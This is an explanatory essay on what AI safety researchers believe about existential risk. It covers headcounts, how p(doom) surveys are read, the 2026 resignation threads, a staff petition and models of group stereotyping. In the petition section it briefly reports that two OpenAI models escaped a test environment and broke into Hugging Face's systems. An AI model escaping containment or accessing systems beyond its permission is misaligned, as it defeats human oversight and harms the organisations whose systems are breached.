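# What AI safety researchers believe and what their best-known figures say: the survey evidence

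## Who counts as an AI safety researcher, and what there is to measure

AI safety is the field of research on preventing advanced artificial intelligence from doing severe harm. Its members study how people might misuse AI systems, how a system might come to pursue goals its makers never intended, and how societies might hand over control to AI without noticing. The field began around 2000 with a few people outside universities and now has more than a thousand. Journalists, politicians and other scientists often want to know what these researchers believe about the danger, and they usually rely on a well-known person or a single number.

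Surveys give conflicting estimates of existential risk from AI. In February 2026, AI safety leaders who answered a survey before an invitation-only summit gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. AI researchers had given a median of 5% on a similar question, with no end date, in the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). People quote each figure as what "the experts" think. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still used the 2023 survey as its human benchmark when comparing the answers of 241 language models.

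Both figures can be accurate because they describe different people at different times. Here, an AI researcher is someone who publishes or works on AI in general, and most do not work on safety. An AI safety researcher mainly does technical or governance research on preventing severe harm from advanced AI. Technical research includes interpretability (finding out what goes on inside a model) and testing models for dangerous abilities. Governance research deals with laws, standards and company rules.

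Surveys define AI safety research differently. Grace and colleagues asked respondents about any AI research "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems", and one version of their question gave reducing bias in AI decisions as an example. Many people who work on bias would not say they belong to the AI safety field, and many in the field would agree.

### Who does the work, and how many they are

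Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* traces the modern field to his work there. Most academics stayed out of the field until recently. Today AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do much of the research, and nonprofits such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR also do a good deal of it. There are also university groups, such as Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

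AI safety is a close-knit field. Transformer reported that Coefficient Giving, a foundation with roots in the effective altruism movement, had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024 (the foundation is also Transformer's main funder). Many researchers live in the San Francisco Bay Area or London and have colleagues who are also their friends, housemates or partners. A hundred survey answers from people who share offices, funders and reading lists therefore carry less independent information than a hundred from strangers.

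The most detailed public headcount dates from September 2025. Its compiler searched for AI safety organisations with Google and an AI research tool, visited their websites, and estimated how many full-time equivalents at each worked on safety. The total was roughly 1,100 people, with about 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. The same person had estimated 400 in 2022.

The total is approximate. It counts people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, or that the compiler recognised as such, so it misses academics who do the same work under another label. A member of the Berkeley center put its technical staff at about 18, but the list had 10. The list also includes few Chinese groups. Other errors inflate the total. An employee of a Cambridge research centre with 25 people on the list thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant, and one nonprofit,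 Apart Research, appears twice, with 10 people and then with 40. The non-technical half also includes 79 people at advocacy groups, which mainly campaign, and most of these people would fall outside the definition above.

Newer figures are narrower in scope. In March, Olson (2026) estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people at AI companies who focus on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Around the same time, published figures put OpenAI's safety staff at roughly 200, compared with 25 in the 2025 headcount. Hiring probably explains only part of that difference. A company's "safety staff" can include people who moderate content, attack models to find their weak points or write policy, and a stricter list excludes most of them.

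The 2025 total is also probably out of date. Research fellowships, the usual way into the field, expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish their programmes in 2026, about twice the 2025 total. Not all of them will stay, but if even half do, the typical AI safety researcher is now quite junior and new to the field, unlike the people who speak for it in public.

Who counts as an AI safety researcher matters because a survey needs a sampling frame, the list of people it can invite. Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers by writing to people who had published at six leading venues, but AI safety has no equivalent list. Much of its research appears on web forums or stays inside companies, so survey organisers have had to rely on people they could reach, such as the guests at a summit or the alumni of a fellowship. As a result, surveys differ in whom they count as part of the field.

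### Four sets of beliefs

The claim that "AI safety people think we are probably doomed" could mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

It could be about AI safety researchers' first-order beliefs, meaning what they themselves think of the danger. This is the hardest of the four to find out, for the reasons just given.

The first-order beliefs of AI researchers in general are a bad stand-in for those of safety researchers, though they are better documented. AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey, estimates in its *FAQ* that at most roughly 10.3% of respondents belonged to the AI safety community. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gave the same statements to safety researchers and other AI researchers. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the claim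 that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, while academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Only about ten safety researchers took part, so the exact size of the gap is unreliable, but its direction is unsurprising.

People who worry about AI are more likely to become safety researchers, so such a gap would appear whether or not their worry is justified. The same self-selection occurs in any audience that chooses to attend. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people about to attend a Harvard event on the subject answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey. Their mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers surveyed earlier. The paper attributes the difference partly to self-selection and partly to altered wording and the two years of AI progress in between.

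The third possibility is that the speaker works in AI safety and is describing colleagues. A belief about what others in a group believe is a second-order belief, and it can be badly wrong even when everyone is honest about their own views. It can still affect behaviour, since researchers who wrongly think they are alone in a view may keep it to themselves. Grace and colleagues came close to measuring second-order beliefs among AI researchers when they asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would outdo humans at every task; 44% said "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot". These answers measure the size of the disagreement but not its direction, so they don't show whether people think their colleagues are more or less cautious than they are.

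The last thing to measure is what outsiders think the field believes. AI Impacts notes that people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, which its surveys contradict. A more recent assumption is that only campaigners are worried. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, treats it as news that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. The news media shape these impressions mainly through the people they choose to feature. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for NPR's audience, describes a debate among many factions and illustrates it with six people: Timnit Gebru, Dario Amodei, David Sacks, Steve Bannon, Geoffrey Hinton and Fei-Fei Li. None of the six does AI safety research, as defined above, as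 their main job.

### What p(doom) leaves out

When people ask a researcher for a number, they usually want p(doom), the researcher's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably bad and permanent outcome. Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that there is no standard method for estimating it, that many people give no time span, and that "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation.

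These differences can change the meaning of an answer. One difference is in the outcome. Someone can expect humans to lose control of AI and still think that most people would survive. A September 2026 report by Chivers (2026) was headlined *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, but the safety researcher Paul Christiano, whom the report quotes, had warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

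Risk estimates are also hard to compare when they cover different time spans or depend on different conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) reports two estimates of the risk of extinction. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50% without saying by when. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Because the second figure applies only if that condition holds, it can't be read as an overall estimate. For illustration, someone who gives that figure might also think that regulation or a slowdown has an even chance of happening and would cut the risk to 10%. Their overall estimate would then be 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%, which is lower than Irving's.

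Lists of p(doom) figures leave all of this out, and they disagree with each other. Grey and Segerie list Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, at 10–20%, while *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives his figure as about 50%. Grey and Segerie's list ranges from 0% to 99.9%, and its "expert estimates" include those of the investor Marc Andreessen and the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin. The list covers famous people who have named a number, so it gives very little indication of how common each number is.

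Even a careful survey comes out differently depending on who cites it. Grey and Segerie give the 2023 result as a mean extinction risk of 14.4% within 100 years. Other writers give it as 5% or as 16.2%. All three figures are in the original: 14.4% is the mean for a version of the question with a hundred-year limit, while 5% and 16.2% are the median and the mean for a version without one. (Both versions also asked about "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which tends to drop out in the retelling.)

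### Mean, median and the shape of the answers

How can one question have an average answer of 5% and also of 16%? Imagine that ten researchers give these probabilities, in per cent:

0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 15, 40, 80

The median is the middle of the ordered list, here halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, so it is 5%. The mean is the sum divided by ten, which is 16.3%. Two people's answers make up most of that sum. If the most worried person had said 20% instead of 80%, the mean would fall to 10.3% and the median would stay at 5%. The real answers from 2023 are distributed roughly like this, with many clustered at the low end and a long tail of higher ones.

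The median is closer to what an ordinary member of the group would say, and a few extreme answers have little effect on it. The mean takes into account how worried the worried people are. Neither is the "true" figure, and both can mislead in the same way. If five researchers say 2% and five say 48%, the mean and the median are both 25%, which none of the ten believes. Only the full distribution (how many people gave each answer) would show that the group is split into two camps.

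You also need the distribution to judge whether a particular person's estimate is unusual. In the list of ten above, one in five researchers says 40% or more, even though 40% is eight times the median. Among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, between 41% and 51% put the risk at 10% or more, depending on the wording, although the median was 5% on most versions of the question.

### Two hypotheses

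There are two common but opposing suspicions about the people who speak for AI safety. The first is that visible figures, whose statements about AI risk reach far more people than a typical researcher's do, hold more extreme views than the rest of the field. Those views could be extreme in either direction, since confident dismissals of the risk also spread widely. The second is that people in the field are more worried in private than their public statements suggest.

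Some insiders support the second suspicion. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote in a post, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while telling him of their fear. Coxon had worked on training models, not on safety, and he could only report on people who chose to confide in him. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company's internal review set a "much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. But the bias may not always be toward playing down the danger. According to the same article, company leaders can also talk it up to present themselves as the people best placed to handle it.

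Both suspicions could be right at once, and then a simple comparison would miss them. Write *x* for what a well-known researcher privately believes, *s* for what that researcher says in public, and *m* for the field's median in an anonymous survey. The gap that an outsider can see is

*s* − *m* = (*x* − *m*) − (*x* − *s*)

where the first bracket is how far the person stands from the field and the second is how much the person holds back. A researcher who privately believes 50%, says 25%, and belongs to a field with a median of 25% looks perfectly typical. So a test of the first hypothesis has to place named people on a measured distribution, and ideally use their private answers to do it. For the second, the evidence has to come from the same people, or at least the same kind of people, answering both in public and in confidence.

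## The 2026 extinction warnings and the petition by AI company staff

Jacob Coxon's remark about what executives say in private comes from a seven-post thread he published on X on the evening of 8 September 2026. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability. The worry about self-improvement is that AI systems that design their own successors could reach that level before anyone knows how to control them.

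Two Anthropic colleagues backed Coxon the same night. Evan Hubinger leads the company's Alignment Science team (alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). He wrote that Coxon was correct and personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, posted a longer statement in a personal capacity.

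Coxon's first post had 167 million views on 12 September, when Geudens (2026) reproduced it in *What will actually cause AI to ‘kill all humans’*. A day later, paddo (2026) put the figure at 169 million in *I Agree With Jacob*. Hubinger's reply had 37.2 million views in the copy that Marcus (2026) published in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. A view on X only means that the post appeared on a screen, so far fewer people probably read each post.

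Little in Coxon's warning was new. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with two earlier resignations. Jan Leike made nearly the same complaint when he left OpenAI in May 2024, and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post when he left Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million in two days. The posts by Coxon, Leike and Sharma and Hubinger's reply drew about 213 million views in total, 79% of them on Coxon's. Coxon is the only one of the four who did not work on safety.

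Lichtenberg's explanation is partly that by September most Americans opposed having a data centre near them and were readier to hear bad things about AI companies. He also points out that people can come to find a claim more plausible just because they keep meeting it, whether or not it is true. On either explanation, view counts are a poor guide to how many researchers agree.

### What they said about themselves and about their colleagues

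Only Hubinger gave a probability, and he gave it for himself alone.

| | Own belief | Claim about colleagues | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | No other human activity is as dangerous; no probability | The people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade; many executives and senior researchers tone down their fears in the press | 169 million |
| Hubinger | More than 10% that AI kills all humans within a decade | "We" believe AI could kill all humans | 37.2 million |
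| Marks | Hopes his work will make extinction-level outcomes less likely; no probability | AI developers believe AI could cause extinction or something similarly bad; senior staff are more concerned; many staff want to slow down | Not shown on the archived post |

Hubinger's "more than 10%" is only a lower bound, so his actual estimate could be 11% or 60%. GDN Online reported that he called the risk from existing models "low". He worries instead about superintelligence that arises from AI improving itself, as he wrote in a remark quoted by Thompson (2026) in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*.

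The three also gave different timeframes. Coxon wrote of the end of the decade and Hubinger of the next ten years, while Marks thought extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" could come in the next few years. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) opened by reporting that all three warned AI could destroy humans "this decade", although Hubinger had given a longer period.

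A survey could test the claims about colleagues, since they are about how beliefs are distributed, but as worded they would be very hard to refute. Coxon's sentence "The people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all" gives neither a share of people nor a probability. A testable version would need both, for example that at least half of the technical staff at OpenAI and Anthropic put the chance at 10% or more by 2030. As written, the sentence would be true if every employee said 1%, because 1% is enough for "could". It would arguably also be true if a third of them said 50% and the rest said zero.

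Coxon's thread suggests that staff attitudes to the risk differ by employer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes him as writing that OpenAI staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that Anthropic staff understand the risks well but feel "locked in a race to get there first". If he is right, a combined figure for the two companies would not accurately describe the staff of either.

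Marks made the most testable claim of the three when he wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". A survey could test this by asking staff for their rank and how probable they think extinction is. If concern does rise with rank, one possible reason is that senior staff know more about unreleased models. Another is that they joined earlier, when the companies were small and attracted a larger proportion of people who already worried about AI.

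Politicians and journalists mostly repeated the claims about colleagues unchanged. Fortune (2026) quoted Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligence, as saying that "the very people building this technology admit" it could threaten humanity's future. Thompson wrote that people building AI widely share Coxon's attitude, though one might hope he was "a neurotic outlier". The evidence Thompson gave at that point was Hubinger's reply, which is one person's report about a group he belongs to.

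### Who confirmed the description and who had doubts

Several people at the companies confirmed at least part of what Coxon wrote. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called his account "broadly accurate", Lichtenberg reported. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", according to paddo. Axios' reporters said they had talked to dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI over several months, who had sounded more and more alarmed.

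Hubinger, Marks and Benton are well placed to know what their colleagues think, but all three do safety research at Anthropic. They probably talk most with the people there who worry most, and they know OpenAI and Google less well. Amodei's sentence is about Coxon's views in general, so it may not extend to his description of the staff. The Axios interviews are broader, but they include only people who were willing to talk to reporters, and "increasingly spooked and concerned" is the reporters' impression.

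Other endorsers gave their own views without describing their colleagues'. Chivers listed Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, among the pioneers who backed Coxon. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Christiano expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if companies build it without better alignment, in which case most people "could die". His conditional prediction doesn't show how many researchers agree with him.

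Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI companies, accepted Coxon's account as evidence of thinking that "might be common (presumably not universal)" at the two companies. But he rejected the extinction claim, and argued that AI staff have little expertise in how the world works outside their technical field.

Some AI company employees had also published much milder views than Coxon's before he resigned. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote in July that he did not think the current pace of AI development was dangerous yet, though it might become so. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, wrote that "the most likely outcomes are good" but that the risk of catastrophe was high enough to take seriously. Neither was answering Coxon, and both views are consistent with the claim that AI "could" kill everyone.

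The silence of most other employees is harder to interpret. An Anthropic employee who thought Coxon had misdescribed the staff would have had to contradict the chief executive in public while the company was preparing to sell shares on the stock market. An employee who agreed with Coxon might also have stayed quiet because of the planned share sale.

Critics also objected that the warnings were marketing. They argued that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful, or to bring in regulation that only large companies can afford. Warnings given for those reasons would not be evidence of what the people giving them believe. Coxon's financial motive is weak, since he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his equity would have vested. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers the wider charge by arguing that AI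 company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies and, citing an AI Impacts survey, that researchers without company ties worry too. His first point is good evidence that the leaders are sincere, but it doesn't show what the rest of their staff think.

Thompson was more troubled that these people write that someone should stop them and then go back to building more powerful AI. Marks's explanation was that developers carry on because of commercial incentives and because they think less responsible rivals would otherwise build it first. Someone with that second belief could put the risk at 30% and keep working there, so staying in the job is weak evidence of low concern.

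### The July petition

Six weeks before Coxon resigned, employees of several AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It went online on 28 July, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The signers wrote that AI could lead to "a dramatically better future", but that its abilities might grow "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They added that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so society "may need the option to buy time".

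The petition's signers asked only that the US government support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" once AI systems do much of the research. They did not ask any company to slow down now, and they did not mention extinction or give any probabilities.

The user akrolsmir saved a copy of the list on the day it came out (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). It had 1,134 signers, 867 named and 267 anonymous.

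| Employer | Signers on 28 July | Share of all signers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

Another copy of the site showed 1,171 signers. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the count had passed 1,200 by 29 July, and in September reported more than 1,300. So the first day's total was close to nine tenths of the September one. Most signers must have heard about the statement by the time it came out, probably from colleagues. If so, the split by employer partly reflects where the organisers had friends.

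The share of Google's staff who signed would mean little, since the company employs well over 100,000 people and most of them have nothing to do with frontier AI. The share of Anthropic's staff depends heavily on the headcount used. If the company had 3,000 employees in July, its 533 signers would be 18% of them, and if it had 6,000, they would be 9% (both headcounts are only for illustration). The share of Anthropic's researchers who signed would be more useful, but calculating it would require a breakdown by job of both the signers and the staff. Many signers gave no job title, and those who did include recruiters, an account executive and a network engineer.

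The list also can't serve as a sample of AI safety researchers, because the statement was for staff of AI companies and so left out most people doing safety research at nonprofits, universities and government institutes. It does include many safety researchers, such as Leike, Hubinger, Marks, and Rohin Shah, Victoria Krakovna and Neel Nanda of Google.

### What a signature is evidence of

A signature is good evidence that someone supports the text, or at least doesn't object to it enough to refuse to sign. People who disagree about nearly everything else could sign this text. Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly gave the conditional 70% estimate of extinction risk, and Kratzer, who expects things to go well, both signed, and their signatures count equally.

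akrolsmir's copy also has the 70 comments that signers had left by then, and they vary about as much. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called building AI smarter than humans without knowing how to control it "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Danny Sawyer of Google signed although he thought that an attempt to set the pace could do more harm than good, because he would rather people planned it properly than improvised it in a crisis. Dylan Moore of OpenAI did not want the United States to slow down while its competitors kept going. And only about 6% of signers left a comment, so these are presumably the people who felt most strongly or had reservations to explain.

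Even people who knew many of the signers disagreed about what the signers wanted. Marks, who signed, wrote that many staff "desperately want to slow down" and that this was the intent of the letter. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that he had talked to many signers and "they don't want a pause". Both could be right, since slowing down is not the same as pausing and the two men know different people. But each was giving his own impression of what other people wanted.

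We can't tell how many employees are worried from the number of signatures either, because that number also depends on how likely worried and unworried employees are to sign. As an example, we can imagine a company with 5,000 employees and count an employee as worried if they put the risk of extinction at 10% or more.

- Suppose half the staff are worried. If 15% of the worried and 5% of the others sign, the petition gets 375 + 125 = 500 signatures.
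- Suppose only a fifth are worried, but they are keener. If 40% of them and 2.5% of the others sign, it gets 400 + 100 = 500 signatures.

The same 500 signatures could come from a company where 50% of staff are worried or one where 20% are. You can't tell which without knowing what share of worried staff signed, and learning that requires asking people who didn't sign.

People may also agree with a text but not sign it. Some never hear of it, and others dislike open letters, fear for their job or visa, or don't want the US government to lead the effort. A few may think the request is too weak. One signer, Stephanie Chan of Google, names Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as someone who has publicly supported the ability to slow down. But he is not among the twenty names the organisers put at the top of the list, which include Amodei and several chief scientists.

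The anonymous signatures are relevant to whether people are more worried in private than in public. Of those on the list on 28 July, 267 people, almost a quarter, had signed anonymously, even though Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed openly. Since that many people wanted anonymity for such a mild statement, some employees probably hold back stronger views too. The list doesn't show how many do, or whether those views express more worry or less.

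By September more than 1,300 AI company employees had signed the petition, which calls loss of control over AI "a real risk". The signers are not a random sample, but their number is still a minimum for how many employees endorse that statement. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that only outside campaigners worry about losing control of AI.

The best-known earlier petition was a single sentence published by the Center for AI Safety in 2023 and signed by hundreds of scientists, company leaders and other public figures. In Geudens's summary, they agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Unlike the signers of *Pacing the Frontier*, they had to accept that extinction is a risk worth acting on, but they did not have to say how likely they thought it was or what anyone should do about it. A person who put the risk at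 1% could sincerely sign, since a 1% chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million.

Some of the 2026 signers cared less about the request to Washington than about what their colleagues would learn from the list. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, thought that rival companies and countries could coordinate once everyone saw that "all the rest of us also think we need to slow this down". Both wanted to correct their colleagues' beliefs about what others think. Colleagues can learn from the list that many others support building the tools. But Klingner's claim that everyone else thinks a slowdown is needed goes further than the text he signed, and a colleague who relied on it would overestimate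 how much the signers agree.

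## How distinctive views come to stand for a whole group

People often overestimate how common a view is in a group, and researchers have found several reasons. One is that traits that set a group apart come to mind more easily than traits it shares with everyone else. Another is that people may hear mostly from unusual members of the group, which could mislead even someone with a perfect memory. Nearly all the evidence comes from studies of political parties, minorities and social media. It is good evidence that such errors happen, but much weaker evidence of how large they are for AI safety.

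### The representativeness model

Only about 17% of Florida's residents are 65 or over, yet many Americans think of it as a state full of old people. *Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2016) uses this example to introduce a model of how people form beliefs about groups. Florida's largest age bracket is 19 to 44, as in the rest of the country, but old people come to mind first because they make up a larger share of the population there than in other states.

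The model calls this property representativeness. If *p* is the share of a group with some trait and *q* is the share of a comparison group with the same trait, then the trait's representativeness is *p*/*q*. An observer gives too much weight to traits for which this ratio is high. Bordalo and colleagues describe several ways to do the weighting, and the simplest to work with is

perceived share ∝ *p* × (*p*/*q*)^θ

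The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". You calculate the right-hand side for every trait and divide each result by the total, so the perceived shares add up to 100%. θ (theta) sets how strongly representativeness distorts the observer's beliefs. When θ is 0, the perceived shares equal the true shares, and the distortion grows as θ rises.

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people swap a hard question for an easier one. Asked how hair colour is distributed among the Irish, people think about which hair colour distinguishes the Irish, so they overestimate the share of redheads, which is about 10%. They aren't just confusing the share of Irish people who have red hair with the share of red-haired people who are Irish. The second share is tiny because Ireland is a small country, so that confusion would make them guess too low.

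### A worked example

This example applies the formula to AI safety, using invented numbers. Suppose we sort safety researchers and AI researchers by how likely they think AI is to cause human extinction this century, and that θ is 1.

| Probability of extinction | Safety researchers (*p*) | AI researchers (*q*) | *p*/*q* | *p* × *p*/*q* | Perceived share of safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
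| Under 10% | 30% | 65% | 0.46 | 0.14 | 8% |
| 10–50% | 50% | 30% | 1.67 | 0.83 | 47% |
| Over 50% | 20% | 5% | 4.00 | 0.80 | 45% |

One in five safety researchers puts the chance of extinction above 50%, but the observer thinks nearly half do. The observer also thinks almost none put it below 10%, when 30% do. This group is larger than the most worried one, but its view is even more common among AI researchers, so it doesn't distinguish the safety field.

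The result depends a lot on θ, the strength of the distortion. The perceived share above 50% is 32% when θ is 0.5 and 69% when θ is 2. So the model predicts the direction of the effect quite firmly, but it predicts the size only if you already know θ.

In the example, the observer is right that safety researchers are more worried than AI researchers, but exaggerates the difference. Psychologists call the accurate part of a stereotype its "kernel of truth". The observer also distorts the views of AI researchers when comparing them with the safety field. Their perceived split is 88/11/1, which makes them look even less worried than they are. The true gap between the two groups in the share above 50% is 15 percentage points, while the perceived gap is 44.

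Bordalo and colleagues prove a general version of this. If *p*/*q* keeps rising as you move up a scale, as it does in the table, the observer will overestimate the average of the group that is higher on the scale and underestimate the average of the other, whatever the exact weighting. If two groups have the same average but one has more people at both ends, the observer gets that group's average right but thinks it is more divided than it is.

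How a group is perceived depends as much on the comparison group as on the group itself. The observer might instead compare the same safety researchers with campaigners against AI. In this example, also invented, 10% of campaigners put the chance of extinction under 10%, 30% put it between 10% and 50%, and 60% put it above 50%. The perceived split of safety researchers then becomes 50/46/4. The field now looks calm, even though the researchers' views are the same, because they are more cautious about high numbers than the campaigners are. A journalist who has just interviewed machine learning professors could therefore describe the same researchers quite differently from one who has just come from a protest.

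### Experiments with T-shirts and surveys of voters

To test whether the comparison group has this effect, Bordalo and colleagues showed 301 people a picture of 25 cartoon girls next to 25 cartoon boys. Thirteen of the girls wore purple T-shirts and twelve wore green. Some participants saw boys wearing the same mix of colours. Others saw boys wearing blue instead of green, which made green distinctive of the girls and blue distinctive of the boys. Participants had 15 seconds to look, long enough to notice differences but too short to count the shirts.

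When neither shirt colour was distinctive, 35% of participants wrongly named the less common colour as the more common one, compared with 46% when the less common colour was distinctive. There was actually one more purple shirt than shirts of the other colour. On average, participants estimated that there were 0.54 more purple shirts when neither colour was distinctive, and 0.72 fewer when the other colour was.

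This is good evidence that comparison can change beliefs, because the girls' shirts were exactly the same. But the effect is much smaller than the jump from 20% to 45% in the invented example. It was also less reliable when the types had a natural order, as probabilities of extinction do. In those experiments, the effect went in the predicted direction in only three of five samples, and the pooled result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.062).

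The pattern is clearer in real political opinions. Bordalo and colleagues used two American surveys in which people gave their own position on an issue and said where they thought a typical liberal or conservative, or each party, stood. In 109 of 111 comparisons between these beliefs and the groups' actual answers, people thought the two sides were further apart than they were, by an average of 0.62 points on a six- or seven-point scale.

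The size of the error varied roughly as the model predicts. One question was how relevant it is to a moral judgment "whether or not someone cared for someone weak or vulnerable". Most conservatives thought it was relevant. Their mean rating was 4.21 out of 6, but people guessed 3.15. The few conservatives who thought it irrelevant were distinctive, because so few liberals agreed with them. Another question was whether it can ever be right to kill a human being. The most distinctive conservative answer was also the most common one, and people's guesses were off by only 0.09 points.

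In *The Parties in our Heads*, Ahler and Sood (2017) looked at who belongs to each party rather than what its supporters think. In March 2015 they asked 1,000 Americans what percentage of Democrats and Republicans belonged to groups people associate with those parties.

| Group | True share | Average estimate | Estimate by the party's own supporters | Estimate by the other party's supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
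| Democrats who are black | 24% | 42% | 39% | 46% |
| Democrats in a trade union | 11% | 39% | 37% | 44% |
| Democrats who are gay, lesbian or bisexual | 6% | 32% | 29% | 38% |
| Democrats who are atheist or agnostic | 9% | 29% | 25% | 36% |
| Republicans who earn over $250,000 | 2% | 38% | 33% | 44% |
| Republicans who are evangelical | 34% | 42% | 43% | 44% |
| Republicans who are Southern | 36% | 40% | 40% | 44% |
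| Republicans aged 65 or over | 21% | 39% | 38% | 44% |

People were worse at judging the other party, but they were also very wrong about their own. Republicans presumably know many Republicans, and they still thought a third of them earned over $250,000. So belonging to a group is not much protection against stereotypes of it. (Alignment researchers also misjudged each other when a 2024 survey asked them to predict their colleagues' answers.)

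For seven of the eight groups, the people who paid the most attention to politics made the largest errors. Ahler and Sood suggest that the news media spread these images of the parties, so people who follow the news most closely see more of them. They caution that the link between attention and error is only a correlation.

The researchers also tested some less interesting explanations, with 91 to 98 people answering each version of the questions. Respondents were just as wrong when the researchers paid them for accurate answers, which suggests they weren't exaggerating on purpose to insult the other side. Trouble with percentages didn't seem to explain much either, since making the answers for all the groups add up to 100 reduced the average error only slightly. Telling people how common each group was in the whole population didn't reduce it at all.

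### How much of this is just bad guessing?

A more serious objection to the party figures is that it looks almost as if people gave the same answer to every question. The true shares in the table range from 2% to 36%, but the average estimates all lie between 29% and 42%.

Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025), in *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups*, offer an explanation that doesn't involve stereotypes. People who are unsure about a percentage shift their answer towards what they expect for groups in general. This raises very small shares a lot and medium ones a little, which matches the pattern in the table. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers made a similar case, and Weisberg, in *Muslims, Gays, and Vowels*, concludes from it that ordinary errors in judging proportions were enough to explain the data. If that is right,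 an outsider who thinks 40% of safety researchers expect extinction may know nothing in particular about safety researchers.

Some of the overestimation is probably an artefact of asking for percentages, but this can't explain all of it. When Ahler and Sood made answers add up to 100, people underestimated groups that didn't fit the party's image. They thought that 12% of Republicans were non-Christian or had no religion, when 19% were, and that 19% earned under $50,000, when 41% did. A general tendency to give middling answers would not by itself turn 19% into 12%. In the surveys of political positions, uncertainty should have moved guesses about both sides towards the middle of the scale, making the sides look more alike. Instead, in 109 of 111 cases, people thought the sides were further apart than they were.

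Unusual people also stand out when you look at a group directly. A textbook guide by Zanichelli (2016) credits Myron Rothbart and colleagues with showing in 1978 that distinctive members of a group disproportionately affect people's impressions of it. More recently, in *Minority salience and the overestimation of individuals from minority groups*, Kardosh, Sklar and colleagues reported twelve experiments with 942 participants and argued that people notice and remember members of minorities because they are uncommon.

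In some of these experiments, 45% of the faces participants saw were black, but they estimated the share at more than 50%. Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, point out that a pull towards the share people expect a minority to have could not raise an estimate above 50%. They accept that both mechanisms are probably at work. That seems right to me for the party data too, though the balance between the mechanisms could easily differ from one group to another.

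### Popular people and the majority illusion

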